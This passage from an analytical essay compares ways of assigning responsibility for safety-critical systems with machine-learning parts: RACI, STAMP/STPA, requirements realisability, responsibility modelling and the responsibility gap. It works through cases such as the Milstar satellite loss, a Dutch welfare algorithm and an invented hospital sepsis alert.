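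Leplat also suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers share a process or their areas meet. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. A study of the steel industry that Leveson cites found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, though these were only a small share of all areas of activity. Faverge, another researcher she cites, linked such problems to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The vendor and the hospital are an extreme case because they have no common manager.

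### The load tape that nobody tested

The book's clearest case of groups relying on each other is the loss of a Milstar military communications satellite, launched from Cape Canaveral on 30 April 1999 on a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher another $433 million. The Centaur tumbled during its engine burns and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

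The cause was a typing error. An engineer at Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, was preparing the load tape, which holds the values the flight software needs for a particular mission. For one of these values, the engineer typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The wrong value made the software register the rocket's roll rate as zero, so the control system couldn't correct the roll.

Leveson's account of the checks shows how many people could have caught the error:

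- The engineer who had designed the value compared a printout of the tape with the original list by eye. The two used different number formats, and he missed the mistake. He didn't know that a colleague had typed the values in by hand.
- Quality assurance staff verified that the sign-off report had all the right signatures.
- Lockheed Martin's test laboratory ran the flight software with a simulated file built from the correct values.
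- Analex, a contractor hired to check the software independently, had two offices working on it. The Denver office tested with default values. The Cleveland office checked the design value, which was correct.
- Honeywell wrote and tested the software that used the value, but it didn't have the tape.

Nobody tested the software with the actual tape, and each group thought another was doing so. The test laboratory and Analex's Denver office would each have found the error if they had used the real values, but neither realised it could use them. A week before the launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed the roll readings were much lower than expected. They reported this by voicemail and email because they had no formal channel for it. Their colleagues in Denver attributed the readings to expected changes in the new tape.

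All these groups wanted the software to work, and several had the means to test it properly. But their process models of the testing were wrong, as they had mistaken beliefs about who was checking what.

An advocate of RACI could fairly cite this case as evidence for having a single owner. The accident board could not find "a single process owner" for the software process, and a RACI row for "test the software with the flight tape" might have exposed the gap. Leveson would agree with much of this. She calls making everyone responsible for safety "a well-meaning misunderstanding" and points to the American missile programmes of the early 1950s, which did so and had many incidents, especially at the interfaces between subsystems. But an owner alone might not have saved the satellite. The project already had a fully signed sign-off report, and an owner who read it would have believed that the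 testing was complete unless someone reported which values each laboratory had used.

The sepsis case supports a second STAMP prediction, about controllers who work in parallel. Leveson and Thomas note that when two controllers share a process without communicating, responsibility can become diffuse and each can make assumptions about what the other will do. On the sepsis ward, the clinician may watch a patient less closely because the alert is running, while the vendor accepts some missed cases because it expects the clinician to catch them. Designers can reduce this risk by telling each controller what the other is doing. Parallel control also has advantages. For instance, if several operators can each abort a dangerous operation, nobody has to wait for permission.

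### A control structure for the sepsis alert

To apply STPA to the invented sepsis case, the analysts would begin with the loss, which is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment for sepsis came too late. The hazard is that a patient with sepsis goes untreated for longer than a limit set by the hospital. Inverting this gives the main constraint: patients with sepsis must receive treatment within the limit. A second constraint applies if the alert starts to miss cases. The hospital must then find out and have the ward screen patients in another way. (A full analysis would also cover harm from unnecessary treatment.)

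The table below divides these constraints among the three parties. A regulator would sit above the vendor and the hospital.

| Controller | Constraint to enforce | Commands | What the controller must know | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Every released model must detect sepsis reliably in the patients it is meant for | Release, correct or withdraw a model | How the model performs at each hospital and what threshold each one uses | Missed cases, false alarms, thresholds and changes in the type of patient |
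| Hospital | The alert must run only with a threshold tested on the current model and local patients | Set the threshold; accept or refuse an update; suspend the alert | Which version is running, how many cases it misses and whether staff respond to alarms | Notice of updates; a regular comparison of sepsis diagnoses with alarms; reports from the ward |
| Clinician | A patient with sepsis must receive treatment within the limit | Order tests; start or withhold treatment | The patient's condition and how far to trust an alarm or its absence | Examination, test results, alarms and the alert's known rate of missed cases |

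The sepsis alert isn't in the first column because it is part of the clinician's feedback and a process that the vendor and the hospital both control. An alarm makes the clinician act, but Leveson and Thomas warn that triggering a response is not the same as control. A temperature reading is still feedback even when it causes a controller to turn on a fan. The alert would become a controller if it could order antibiotics by itself.

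STAMP helps assign responsibility when the alert misses a patient with sepsis, a case that was hard to place in the RACI matrix. When no alarm sounds, the clinician lacks feedback. The vendor and the hospital are responsible for keeping that feedback reliable, because they control the model and the threshold. The clinician is still responsible for acting on what they can see at the bedside. But if the hospital also makes the clinician responsible for every case the alert misses, it gives them a duty without the information they need to carry it out, and STAMP predicts that the duty will go unmet. The hospital could fix this by having nurses screen patients at set times, independently of the alert.

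The next step is to take each command in the table through the four kinds of unsafe control action. The results would include these:

- The vendor doesn't correct the model although it has begun to miss cases at the hospital.
- The vendor releases an update that lowers the scores while the hospital still uses the threshold for the old model.
- The hospital adjusts its threshold a week after the update goes live.
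- The hospital suspends the alert because of a fault but ends the suspension before anyone has confirmed the repair.

The update that doesn't match the threshold is the accident from the RACI discussion. The analysts would then ask why the vendor might release such an update. A likely reason is that the vendor tested how well the model ranks patients and didn't know that this hospital relied on a fixed threshold. The hospital must therefore tell the vendor its threshold, the vendor must tell the hospital how an update changes the scores, and the update must not go live until the hospital has retested its threshold.

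A RACI matrix could include the same duties, and probably should, but STPA gives the owner of the alert a more systematic way to find them in advance. Someone still has to put the model and the threshold in the same diagram and think of the context in which an update becomes dangerous. Reliability studies of STPA examine how much analysts agree on such things.

The four conditions also expose weaknesses in duties that looked sound in the RACI matrix. The hospital is accountable for monitoring missed cases, and it can suspend the alert. But a missed case produces no alarm, so the hospital can observe it only if someone compares the alert's log with later diagnoses of sepsis. The vendor can retrain the model, but it can't see missed cases unless hospitals send it the results of that comparison. The hospital meets the action condition for updates only if it can refuse them.

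### Mapping a welfare system from a public register

People inside an organisation can ask colleagues who controls what, but outsiders have to rely on what the organisation publishes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry in a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. The entry is for Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits and was developed by a contractor, Bizzomate. Avola applies written legal rules and has no learned component, but the division between developer, deployer and practitioner is the same as on the sepsis ward.

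The researchers drafted a map of the system from the register and other documents. Six people then annotated it in workshops: two municipal staff, two from municipal ombudsmen's offices and two from civil society organisations. The researchers merged the annotated maps into one control structure and carried out the STPA themselves, using a list of nine types of unsafe control action instead of the handbook's four.

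The register stresses that the caseworker makes the final decision. It also records that the city has assessed the risks to data protection and fundamental rights, but not what the city found. The civil society participants wanted to know what was in the incident reports sent to Bizzomate, what happened as a result and who held Bizzomate to account. These are mostly questions about feedback. Municipal staff added the aldermen and the city council, who oversee the project, and the ombudsmen's staff added support organisations and counsellors.

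De Troya and colleagues found in the city's internal assessment that it did not track error rates because it considered errors too "marginal" to quantify. They used this finding to build a loss scenario: if staff handle each complaint separately and nobody looks for patterns, the city may never ask for a correction and Bizzomate may never make one. In STAMP's terms, the developer has the power to fix the tool but lacks observability. In another scenario, a caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law" and wrongly refuses someone benefits based on outdated records.

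These scenarios describe what could happen. The researchers found no evidence in the assessment that the city had violated anyone's rights, and they didn't check how often Avola is wrong. The study covers a single tool, and its participants started from a map the researchers had already drawn, which may have influenced what they added. Still, the study suggests that a public list of roles and safeguards can omit the feedback that makes those safeguards work. The ombudsmen's staff, who care about how a decision affects a citizen, had a more basic reservation. One of them observed that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

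### Accountability without blame

Leveson says organisations must assign responsibility, authority and accountability to each component of the control structure. She also writes that "blame is the enemy of safety". These positions seem to conflict, since being accountable normally means that one can face consequences.

Leveson considers blame a legal or moral concept, not an engineering one, and objects to making it the aim of an accident investigation. Investigators who want someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person, often the operator closest to the accident, and the conditions that led to the mistake remain. Fear of blame also discourages people from reporting problems. In 2005 a Japanese train driver was on the phone, trying to make sure that nobody would report him for a minor infraction, and didn't slow down for a curve. He and 106 passengers died.

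CAST is the method for analysing past accidents with STAMP. Its users identify the constraints that the system violated and examine each level of the control structure to see why the controls were inadequate. They also ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time. They don't look for a single root cause, which is why Leveson accepts that STAMP models will "probably not be useful in law suits".

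Leveson's analysis of Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, shows the value and the limits of STAMP. In May 2000 bacteria contaminated the town's water. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. Stan Koebel, who managed the water utility, had run one well without chlorine and concealed test results that showed contamination. Government representatives argued that he and the utility were solely responsible. Leveson points out that the bacteria had entered through a different, shallow well near a farm after unusually heavy rain. The province had also privatised its water-testing laboratory without considering how this would affect the feedback that reached the environment ministry. Those facts matter a great deal for preventing another outbreak. But Koebel also told health officials that the water was safe, and they passed this on to the public. STAMP can help explain why the system depended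 so heavily on his honesty, but it provides no way to decide how much blame he deserves for lying.

Leveson wants to keep accountability but extend it beyond the person who made the last mistake to the managers who pressured them and the developers whose design made the mistake likely. She thinks punishment is appropriate for gross negligence but otherwise favours fixing the system. She cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's suggestion that being accountable should mean being responsible for finding solutions.

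Much of this fits Bovens's definition of accountability as answering to a forum. In a control structure, the forum is the controller one level up. The hospital's management can ask the clinical lead why the threshold stayed the same for a year, and change the lead's instructions or give the job to someone else. So STAMP can assign role responsibility and one kind of accountability, which is answering to a higher controller for how well one enforced a constraint. It can't assign legal liability or moral blame. Even the exception for gross negligence requires a standard of care, which has to come from law or ethics.

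This kind of accountability works best within one organisation. The vendor and the hospital are side by side in the control structure, so neither answers to the other unless a contract or regulator requires it. This accountability also may not satisfy a patient's family. In 1994 American fighter jets shot down two of their own side's helicopters over Iraq, and the investigation identified 130 factors. Only one officer was court-martialled, and that officer was acquitted. Leveson concludes that the more one knows about an accident, the harder it is to find one person responsible and the easier it is to prevent the next one. That suits an engineer, who wants to prevent accidents, but a family that wants to know who will answer for a death still faces the problem of many hands.

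## Assign a duty only to those able to meet it: the requirements engineering view

Leveson's four conditions for control predict when a duty will fail. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it, turn a similar idea into a rule that nobody should be given a duty they can't meet. The rule grew out of a distinction between the machine that people build and the part of the world they want it to improve.

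### The lift and its motor

Pamela Zave, who developed this distinction with Michael Jackson, traces it to ideas he had worked on for many years. Their fullest statement of it is "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). It has three parts:

- The requirement (R) is a condition in the world that the customer wants to make true.
- The domain knowledge (D) is what holds in the world whatever the machine does.
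- The specification (S) is what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, where it has sensors and switches.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. The requirement, R, is that the lift comes to a floor when someone presses the button there. The software can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so the engineers need some facts about lifts. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. These facts are part of the domain knowledge, D. The specification, S, is then to run the motor upwards until the right sensor comes on, then switch the motor off. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

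The engineers have succeeded when they can show that

D, S ⊨ R

which means that R follows from D and S without any further knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes E, for "environment", instead of D.)

Jackson says the split clarifies the "differing responsibilities" of people who know the domain and people who build software. A programmer can check a program against S without knowing anything about lifts. Suppose the brake wears and the car travels 10 inches after the motor stops. It ends up 1.75 inches above the floor and a passenger trips. The programmer has still met S, and whoever vouched for the stopping distance made the mistake.

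Jackson was writing about kinds of expertise, but the split also suits separate organisations. For the sepsis alert, the vendor would be responsible for S, and the hospital, which knows its patients and staff, for most of D. Someone must still show that D and S together produce R. Jackson gives this job to requirements engineers, but a hospital that buys a finished product may not have any, and the vendor may never have seen the ward.

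A machine can meet its specification and still do something dangerous. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. Software can't detect what a driver wants, so the engineers use a rise in engine speed as a sign of it. But the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when nobody wants to set off.

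Some of the assumptions in D are about people. Van Lamsweerde calls these "expectations" when they prescribe behaviour that the machine can't enforce, such as "a clinician will respond to every alarm". He thinks they may need to be backed by action, such as writing a procedure. Jackson adds that D must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and that human habits are hard to predict. For example, nurses who checked every patient hourly before the hospital bought the alert may stop doing so afterwards, and an assumption in D that they check hourly would then be false.

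### Which agent can hold which goal

KAOS is a goal-based method of requirements engineering. Analysts break a broad goal, such as "safe transportation", into smaller ones that need the cooperation of fewer agents, until each goal can go to a single agent, which can be a person, a device or a program. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002) noticed that nobody had defined when an agent is able to take on a goal, and supplied a definition in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*.

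Each agent has a set of variables it monitors and a set it controls. Several agents can monitor the same variable but only one can control it, which resembles RACI's rule of one accountable party per task. A goal G is realisable by an agent ag if there is some rule for choosing the agent's next action, given what it has monitored and done so far, such that

RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

RUN(ag), the set of all histories the agent could produce by following the rule, has to equal HIST(G), the set of all histories the goal permits. Letier and van Lamsweerde explain why with a controller that must switch on a mine's pump whenever the water is high. A controller that can't monitor the water could comply by running the pump all the time, but this is more restrictive than the goal, so it doesn't count. Similarly, a sepsis alert that sounded for every patient would catch every case but be useless.

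Comparing sets of histories is impractical, so Letier and van Lamsweerde give five simpler conditions and prove that a goal is unrealisable by an agent if and only if at least one of them holds. If C is the set of variables the goal constrains and M is the set of other variables it mentions, then lack of monitorability (M ⊄ Mon(ag) ∪ Ctrl(ag)) means the agent can't see something the goal depends on, and lack of controllability (C ⊄ Ctrl(ag)) means the agent can't change something the goal constrains. The table gives all five conditions, with invented duties from the sepsis case in the last column.

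| Condition | Example from Letier and van Lamsweerde | A sepsis duty that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | Ambulance dispatch software can't observe where the ambulances are | The vendor must correct the model when missed cases rise, but no hospital reports them |
| Lack of controllability | The dispatch software can't make an ambulance set off | The hospital must keep untested updates off the ward, but the vendor installs them remotely |
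| Reference to the future | A gate must open if no train will reach the crossing within a set time | The alert must sound for exactly those patients who will develop sepsis in the next six hours |
| External unachievability | No ambulance is free near the incident | The clinician must start treatment within an hour, but the pharmacy has no suitable drug |
| Unbounded achievement | Any goal to do something "eventually", with no deadline | The vendor must eventually fix the faults that hospitals report |

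Monitorability and controllability in KAOS are close to the observability and action conditions in STAMP, but KAOS has no equivalent of Leveson's process model. A goal is realisable if a suitable rule exists, even if the agent doesn't know it. A clinician who can see every vital sign and prescribe any drug might therefore pass the test without being able to tell which combination of signs means sepsis. The test also covers only one goal at a time, so a person could pass it for each of twenty duties without having time to meet them all.

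### Repairing a goal that nobody can meet

Letier and van Lamsweerde pair each condition with a set of repairs. One they use often is to introduce an accuracy goal, which replaces something the agent can't observe with a substitute it can. In their example, an aircraft's autopilot must enable reverse thrust when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't observe that directly, so the repair splits the goal into three statements:

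1. If the wheel sensor gives pulses, the autopilot enables reverse thrust.
2. The wheel sensor gives pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
3. The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The autopilot can meet the first, and the sensor can meet the second. The third is an assumption about the world, which is false when an aircraft slides on a wet runway without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde suggests this assumption may have contributed to a serious incident with an Airbus A320 at Warsaw.

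A hospital that buys a sepsis alert is making much the same repair. The clinician ought to treat sepsis but can't observe it directly, so the hospital provides a score as a substitute. The accuracy goal is then that the score exceeds the threshold if and only if the patient has sepsis. Engineers can work out when a wheel sensor will mislead the autopilot, but no vendor can promise that a learned score will always match the patient's condition. Letier and van Lamsweerde do allow accuracy goals with tolerances and delays, so the vendor could promise a maximum error rate instead, but someone else would then need a duty that covers the errors.

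One objection to the realisability rule is that a vendor could collect no data from hospitals and then argue that it can't be responsible for missed cases it never sees. The partial answer in KAOS, as in STPA, is that if the vendor lacks monitorability, the analyst then adds a data feed or finds another agent. Analysts also add goals when outside events can defeat an existing one. Because there may be no ambulance available, they add a separate goal that one must always be within 11 minutes of every location, and excuse the dispatch software when that goal fails. Someone must then be responsible for the new goal. The answer is only partial because KAOS can't make a vendor accept the feed or a health service pay for the ambulances.

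### The specification nobody wrote

All of this assumes that someone can write S. The simple program that raises an alarm above a set temperature and heart rate has a one-line specification. The hospital's doctors can read it and object that some patients with sepsis have no fever. A vendor trains a model because nobody knows how to write a line that works better. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of writing a specification to the number of inputs. When a model takes in many values, it is hard to write down either the conditions under which it should work or what it should then do.

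In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) write that the developer's choice of data set and training objective replaces the written specification and defines the system's behaviour implicitly. They ask what anyone can then verify the system against. If the sepsis model gives a low score to a patient who turns out to have sepsis, the score may not violate any written requirement.

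*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tries to keep Jackson and Zave's scheme for machine learning. In its example of a self-driving car, the perception component's goal is to always detect a pedestrian who is crossing, and another component's goal is to brake when a pedestrian crosses. This divides the work clearly, but the perception goal is still a requirement in Jackson's terms, because it refers to pedestrians in the street and a camera supplies only pixels. Nobody can write the corresponding specification, because it would have to say which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian.

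Domain knowledge (D) also becomes harder to assign. As *From Failure to Alignment* points out, learned behaviour depends implicitly on assumptions about the training data and the environment. The sepsis model may depend on the assumption that staff take blood tests on admission, because staff did so in the hospitals that supplied the data. Part of D is then inside the vendor's product. The new hospital is best placed to know that the assumption is false on its own wards and should answer for it, but it can't correct an assumption it has never seen.

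Teams may also fail to document requirements that they could have written down. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria for a public-sector system that classifies text, and found that only 40% had ever been formalised. The development team wrote its own requirements, so the people building the system also decided what it needed to achieve in the world. This was one project, and plenty of ordinary software is also poorly documented, though its rules are at least in the code.

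There is a reasonable reply, which is that tests can serve as the specification. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams that build on large language models increasingly write their requirements as curated test cases, scoring rubrics and thresholds, which they run throughout the system's life. This gives the developer something definite to answer for and the deployer something to inspect. Applied to the sepsis alert, with invented figures, the scheme might look like this:

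- S: the alert flags at least 85% of the sepsis cases in an agreed set of test patients.
- D: the alert performs as well on the hospital's patients as on the test patients, and nurses who screen patients at set times find at least half of the cases the alert misses.
- R: the hospital detects at least 90% of sepsis cases in time.

If the hospital has 200 cases a year, the alert flags 170 of them and the nurses find 15 of the other 30. Together they find 185, or 92.5%, so R holds. The vendor is responsible for the alert's 85% detection rate, and the hospital is responsible for the screening and for checking that its patients resemble the test patients. This is probably the most useful form of the scheme for a learned component, since each party gets a duty it can carry out and check.

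It is still weaker than the original, because D and S guaranteed the right result on every lift journey, but here they allow 15 missed patients a year without identifying which ones. An average can also hide poor results for one group. The alert could flag 85% of cases overall but only 50% in a tenth of the patients, if it flagged about 89% in the rest. The hospital might also estimate the nurses' success from all its patients, even though the cases the alert misses could be the ones nurses find hardest too. Van Lamsweerde warns that such probabilistic requirements are much more complicated to reason about and that engineers have little support for doing so. Kroll and Berzins add that no practical data set can cover everything that might happen in a real environment, so performance in use will fall short of performance in tests.

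### From flood plans to guidewords

Realisability concerns one agent and one goal, whereas analysts use responsibility modelling to find problems in how duties fit together. Russell Lock, Tim Storer, Ian Sommerville and Gordon Baxter developed it for organisations that have to cooperate, especially in emergencies. *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011) defines a responsibility as an agent's duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state, within organisational and social norms. Analysts draw each responsibility, connect it to the agent that holds it, and add the resources the agent needs, such as information, people or time.

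The flood evacuation plan for Carlisle, in the north of England, called for someone to collect information about evacuees but didn't specify whether this was the job of the police, the district council or anyone else. In a diagram of the plan, this duty had no agent attached. Baxter and Sommerville note that this can happen when every agency knows about a duty and assumes that another one has it.

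Their list of ways in which responsibilities go wrong covers more than missing owners:

- Unassigned: no agent has the duty.
- Duplicated: several agents each believe the duty is theirs.
- Uncommunicated: a role carries the duty, but nobody has told the person in that role.
- Misassigned: the agent lacks the ability or resources for the duty.
- Overload: the agent can't carry out all its duties in time.
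- Fragility: nobody can take over if the agent is unavailable.
- Conflict: one agent's duties pull against each other, as when a manager must deliver a project on time and also certify its quality.

Baxter and Sommerville are less worried about misassignment than Letier and van Lamsweerde. They point out that people adapt and often find a way to do a job they weren't equipped for, which is one reason organisations tolerate badly assigned duties for so long. But this adaptability is less reassuring when the person has to compensate for a model whose errors are hard to see.

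Ryan and colleagues, at the University of York, adapted the method for AI. Their diagrams start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and add resources, the things a task produces or needs, such as a training data set or a prediction. Arrows show who is responsible for an occurrence and in which sense, who uses a resource, who is subordinate to whom, and who acts in place of someone else. A plain association covers any other connection.

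The analysts begin with the people and resources involved when the system is in use, then work backwards to the developers and suppliers who influence them. This order helps connect a problem at the bedside to a decision made years earlier. A team that should include clinicians, machine-learning engineers, safety specialists and lawyers then goes through each occurrence with a list of guidewords, which are prompts for thinking about failure:

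- insufficient or partial
- misassigned
- overloaded
- duplicated or in conflict
- missing
- early, late or in the wrong order
- incorrect

For each plausible failure, they work out the effect on safety and on the other actors, and add a task to prevent or reduce it, which also needs an owner. The York list has no separate guideword for duties that nobody has communicated or for duties with no back-up, both of which Baxter and Sommerville include. A team analysing the sepsis alert would benefit from restoring them.

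### The diabetes predictor

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a system they were developing. The system predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor uses it as a second opinion during a consultation and is free to ignore it. It also lists the patient data that most influenced each prediction, such as body mass index.

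The training data came from a patient database that many staff at different clinics had maintained over the years, and many suppliers had written the software tools. There was no formal specification of correct behaviour, so exhaustive testing was impossible. The diagram even includes a box for good practice in AI development with no actor attached, because there was no established guidance for AI medical devices. Ryan and colleagues published this extract from their analysis:

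| Task, and who performs it | Who uses the result | Guideword | Possible failure | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop software tools (suppliers) | Developer | Insufficient | Bugs in tools of unknown quality affect the predictor | Assess the tools |
| Maintain the patient database (clinical staff) | Developer | Insufficient | Gaps in the data make predictions worse for some patients | Check data quality and compensate where possible |
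| Train and assure the predictor (developer) | Clinician | Insufficient | Performance is inconsistent and misleading | Use the explanations; follow patients' progress |
| Train and assure the predictor (developer) | Clinician | Conflict | A wrong prediction affects the clinician's decision | Use the explanations; follow patients' progress; prioritise clinical expertise |
| Train and assure the predictor (developer) | Clinician | Conflict | A correct prediction conflicts with the clinician's view | Use the explanations; follow patients' progress; prioritise clinical expertise |
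| Decide on treatment (clinician) | Patient | Incorrect | A wrong prediction leads to the wrong treatment | Discuss with the patient; use the explanations; prioritise clinical expertise |
| Generate the explanation (predictor) | Clinician | Insufficient | The explanation adds little insight | Discuss with the patient; prioritise clinical expertise |

Five of the seven rows rely at least partly on the clinician, including three where the task that failed was the developer's. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the extra tasks could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations, and that the predictor might increase the clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it. They worry that the clinician could become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for faults others introduced. If the developer neglected to deal with poor training data, for example, they would consider the developer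 morally responsible for the inadequate training but expect the clinician to be held accountable for a wrong diagnosis.

The mitigations also look fragile when read together. Four rows depend on the explanations, yet according to the last row the explanations may add little, because some of the patient data can have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low. The advice to prioritise clinical expertise is also the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. If the prediction is right and the clinician disagrees with it, following the advice would preserve the clinician's mistake. The clinician cannot be sure during the consultation whether the prediction is right, since it concerns the next six months.

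Under Letier and van Lamsweerde's test, a clinician can't be given the duty to "disregard wrong predictions", because it refers to the future and to something the clinician can't monitor. The clinician could instead make an independent assessment, use what the patient tells them and record any disagreement with the predictor. Following patients' progress is also realisable, but it requires records of many patients over many months, so it suits the deployer better than a doctor in a single appointment. The table doesn't list who carries out each mitigation, and adding a column for this would make it easier to notice when most of them go to the same person.

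The developer can't always take the burden back. Ryan and colleagues could clean and select their training data, but they couldn't easily correct for patient groups that were barely in it. Under the realisability rule, the remaining options are to narrow the goal, for instance by not using the predictor for those groups, or to give someone the means to check its results.

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the method finds and reduces real safety problems. Their evidence so far is expert and peer review, and the missing roles and tasks that the analysis uncovered. If the predictor is ever involved in an accident, they suggest returning to the diabetes diagram to check whether their analysis had already identified the cause, though they could not ethically set up such a test. Their other example, the fatal Uber crash, does not provide the missing evidence because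 they drew that diagram from an accident report that had already identified what went wrong.

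## The view that assigning roles cannot close the gap

RACI, STAMP and the realisability rule all assume that careful analysts can find someone fit to hold each duty, or change the system until someone is. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when machines learn, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms they cause. On this view, a better chart would not close the gap.

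### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with devices that don't learn. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He thinks the difference is control. Users learn from an operating manual (or common knowledge, for a candle) what a device will do, so they can decide how to handle it. They are responsible while it behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

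He argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack this control over its later behaviour. They didn't write its rules and can't read them off a trained neural network. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on situations they never saw.
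3. The operators often lack control too, because the machine has information they don't have or works too fast for them to follow.
4. Society can't reasonably give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. So there will be more and more harms for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and might even prove that it will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time. But the lift learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors.

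Matthias also argues in a footnote that statistics don't settle who is responsible for an error, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors. This is a problem for using tests as a specification. In the invented figures for the sepsis alert, the vendor and the nurses all met their targets but 15 patients a year still went undetected, so the targets don't help those patients' families find someone responsible.

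The argument is weaker for a model that stays fixed after release. The vendor of a fixed sepsis model can run it on thousands of past patients and learn a good deal about where it fails, even if the reasons for each score are unclear. The maker of a lift that changes its behaviour every week cannot test it this way.

### Which premise each method would reject

Advocates of RACI could accept everything Matthias says about the machine and still deny that accountability requires control over each output. The hospital's clinical lead can answer for the threshold, whatever score the model gives a particular patient. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note that an institution may designate as accountable someone who didn't directly cause a harm, because of their position, their ability to explain the harm or their ability to pay. Such a designation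 is enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, but it doesn't make the person blameworthy. Smith and Erwin wouldn't separate accountability from control entirely, since they insist that accountability comes with authority.

Leveson agrees with Matthias that responsibility requires control, but her followers would deny that makers and operators have lost control. In STAMP, controlling a process means keeping it within limits, which doesn't require predicting every output. A hospital that can't predict which patient the alert will miss next may still notice that the alert is missing more patients than it did last month, and suspend it. To do this, the hospital needs feedback and a good enough model of how the alert behaves.

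Requirements engineers would accept that nobody can prevent every wrong output, so they would refuse to assign anyone that duty. They would reject the premise that society has to use the machine anyway, at least in its original form. The hospital could stop using the alert for patients who were rare in the training data, or have nurses check for the cases it misses.

Each method makes someone responsible for a threshold, a limit or a decision about where to use the alert, instead of for the alert's score for one patient. Matthias could agree that people should have these duties and still ask who is responsible for a missed patient when everyone has carried them out well.

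### Too many contributors

The problem of many hands can look like Matthias's gap, since in both cases a harm occurs and nobody seems to answer for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described the many-hands problem in government, where many officials contribute to decisions. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper and colleagues summarise the other three as treating "bugs" as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own a product while disclaiming liability for it.

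A perfect record of what everyone knew and did would help an investigator much more with the problem of many hands than with Matthias's gap. Many hands is a problem of too many contributors, and the investigator could use the record to find out, for example, which groups could have tested the Milstar satellite's load tape and why each thought that another was doing so. In Matthias's gap, the investigator would only confirm that nobody had enough knowledge or control to meet the conditions for responsibility.

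Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people in large organisations get away with too many excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excused one person, it would excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. To be responsible, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, not that a particular employee would make a particular mistake.

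Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can be greater than the sum of what its members did wrong. He therefore recommends appointing overseers who monitor how the organisation works and answer for any failure to correct its defects. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because much of what they need to know comes from friendly insiders.

Thompson's overseer is much like the owner of the integrated sepsis system whom a hospital could add to its RACI matrix. So a role chart is a sensible remedy for the problem of many hands. It helps less with Matthias's problem, because assigning someone a role doesn't enable them to predict what the system will do.

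### Blaming the nearest human

Matthias worries that nobody can fairly be held responsible, but in practice people often find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses that term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

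Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the operators estimated it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe.

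In the second case, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled, and the angle between its wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already started to replace the sensors on that model.

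Elish connects such outcomes to formal rules about roles. Under American regulations the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and this rule did not change for decades while computers took over more of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it hands over on time and the aircraft crashes, only the pilot can officially have failed.

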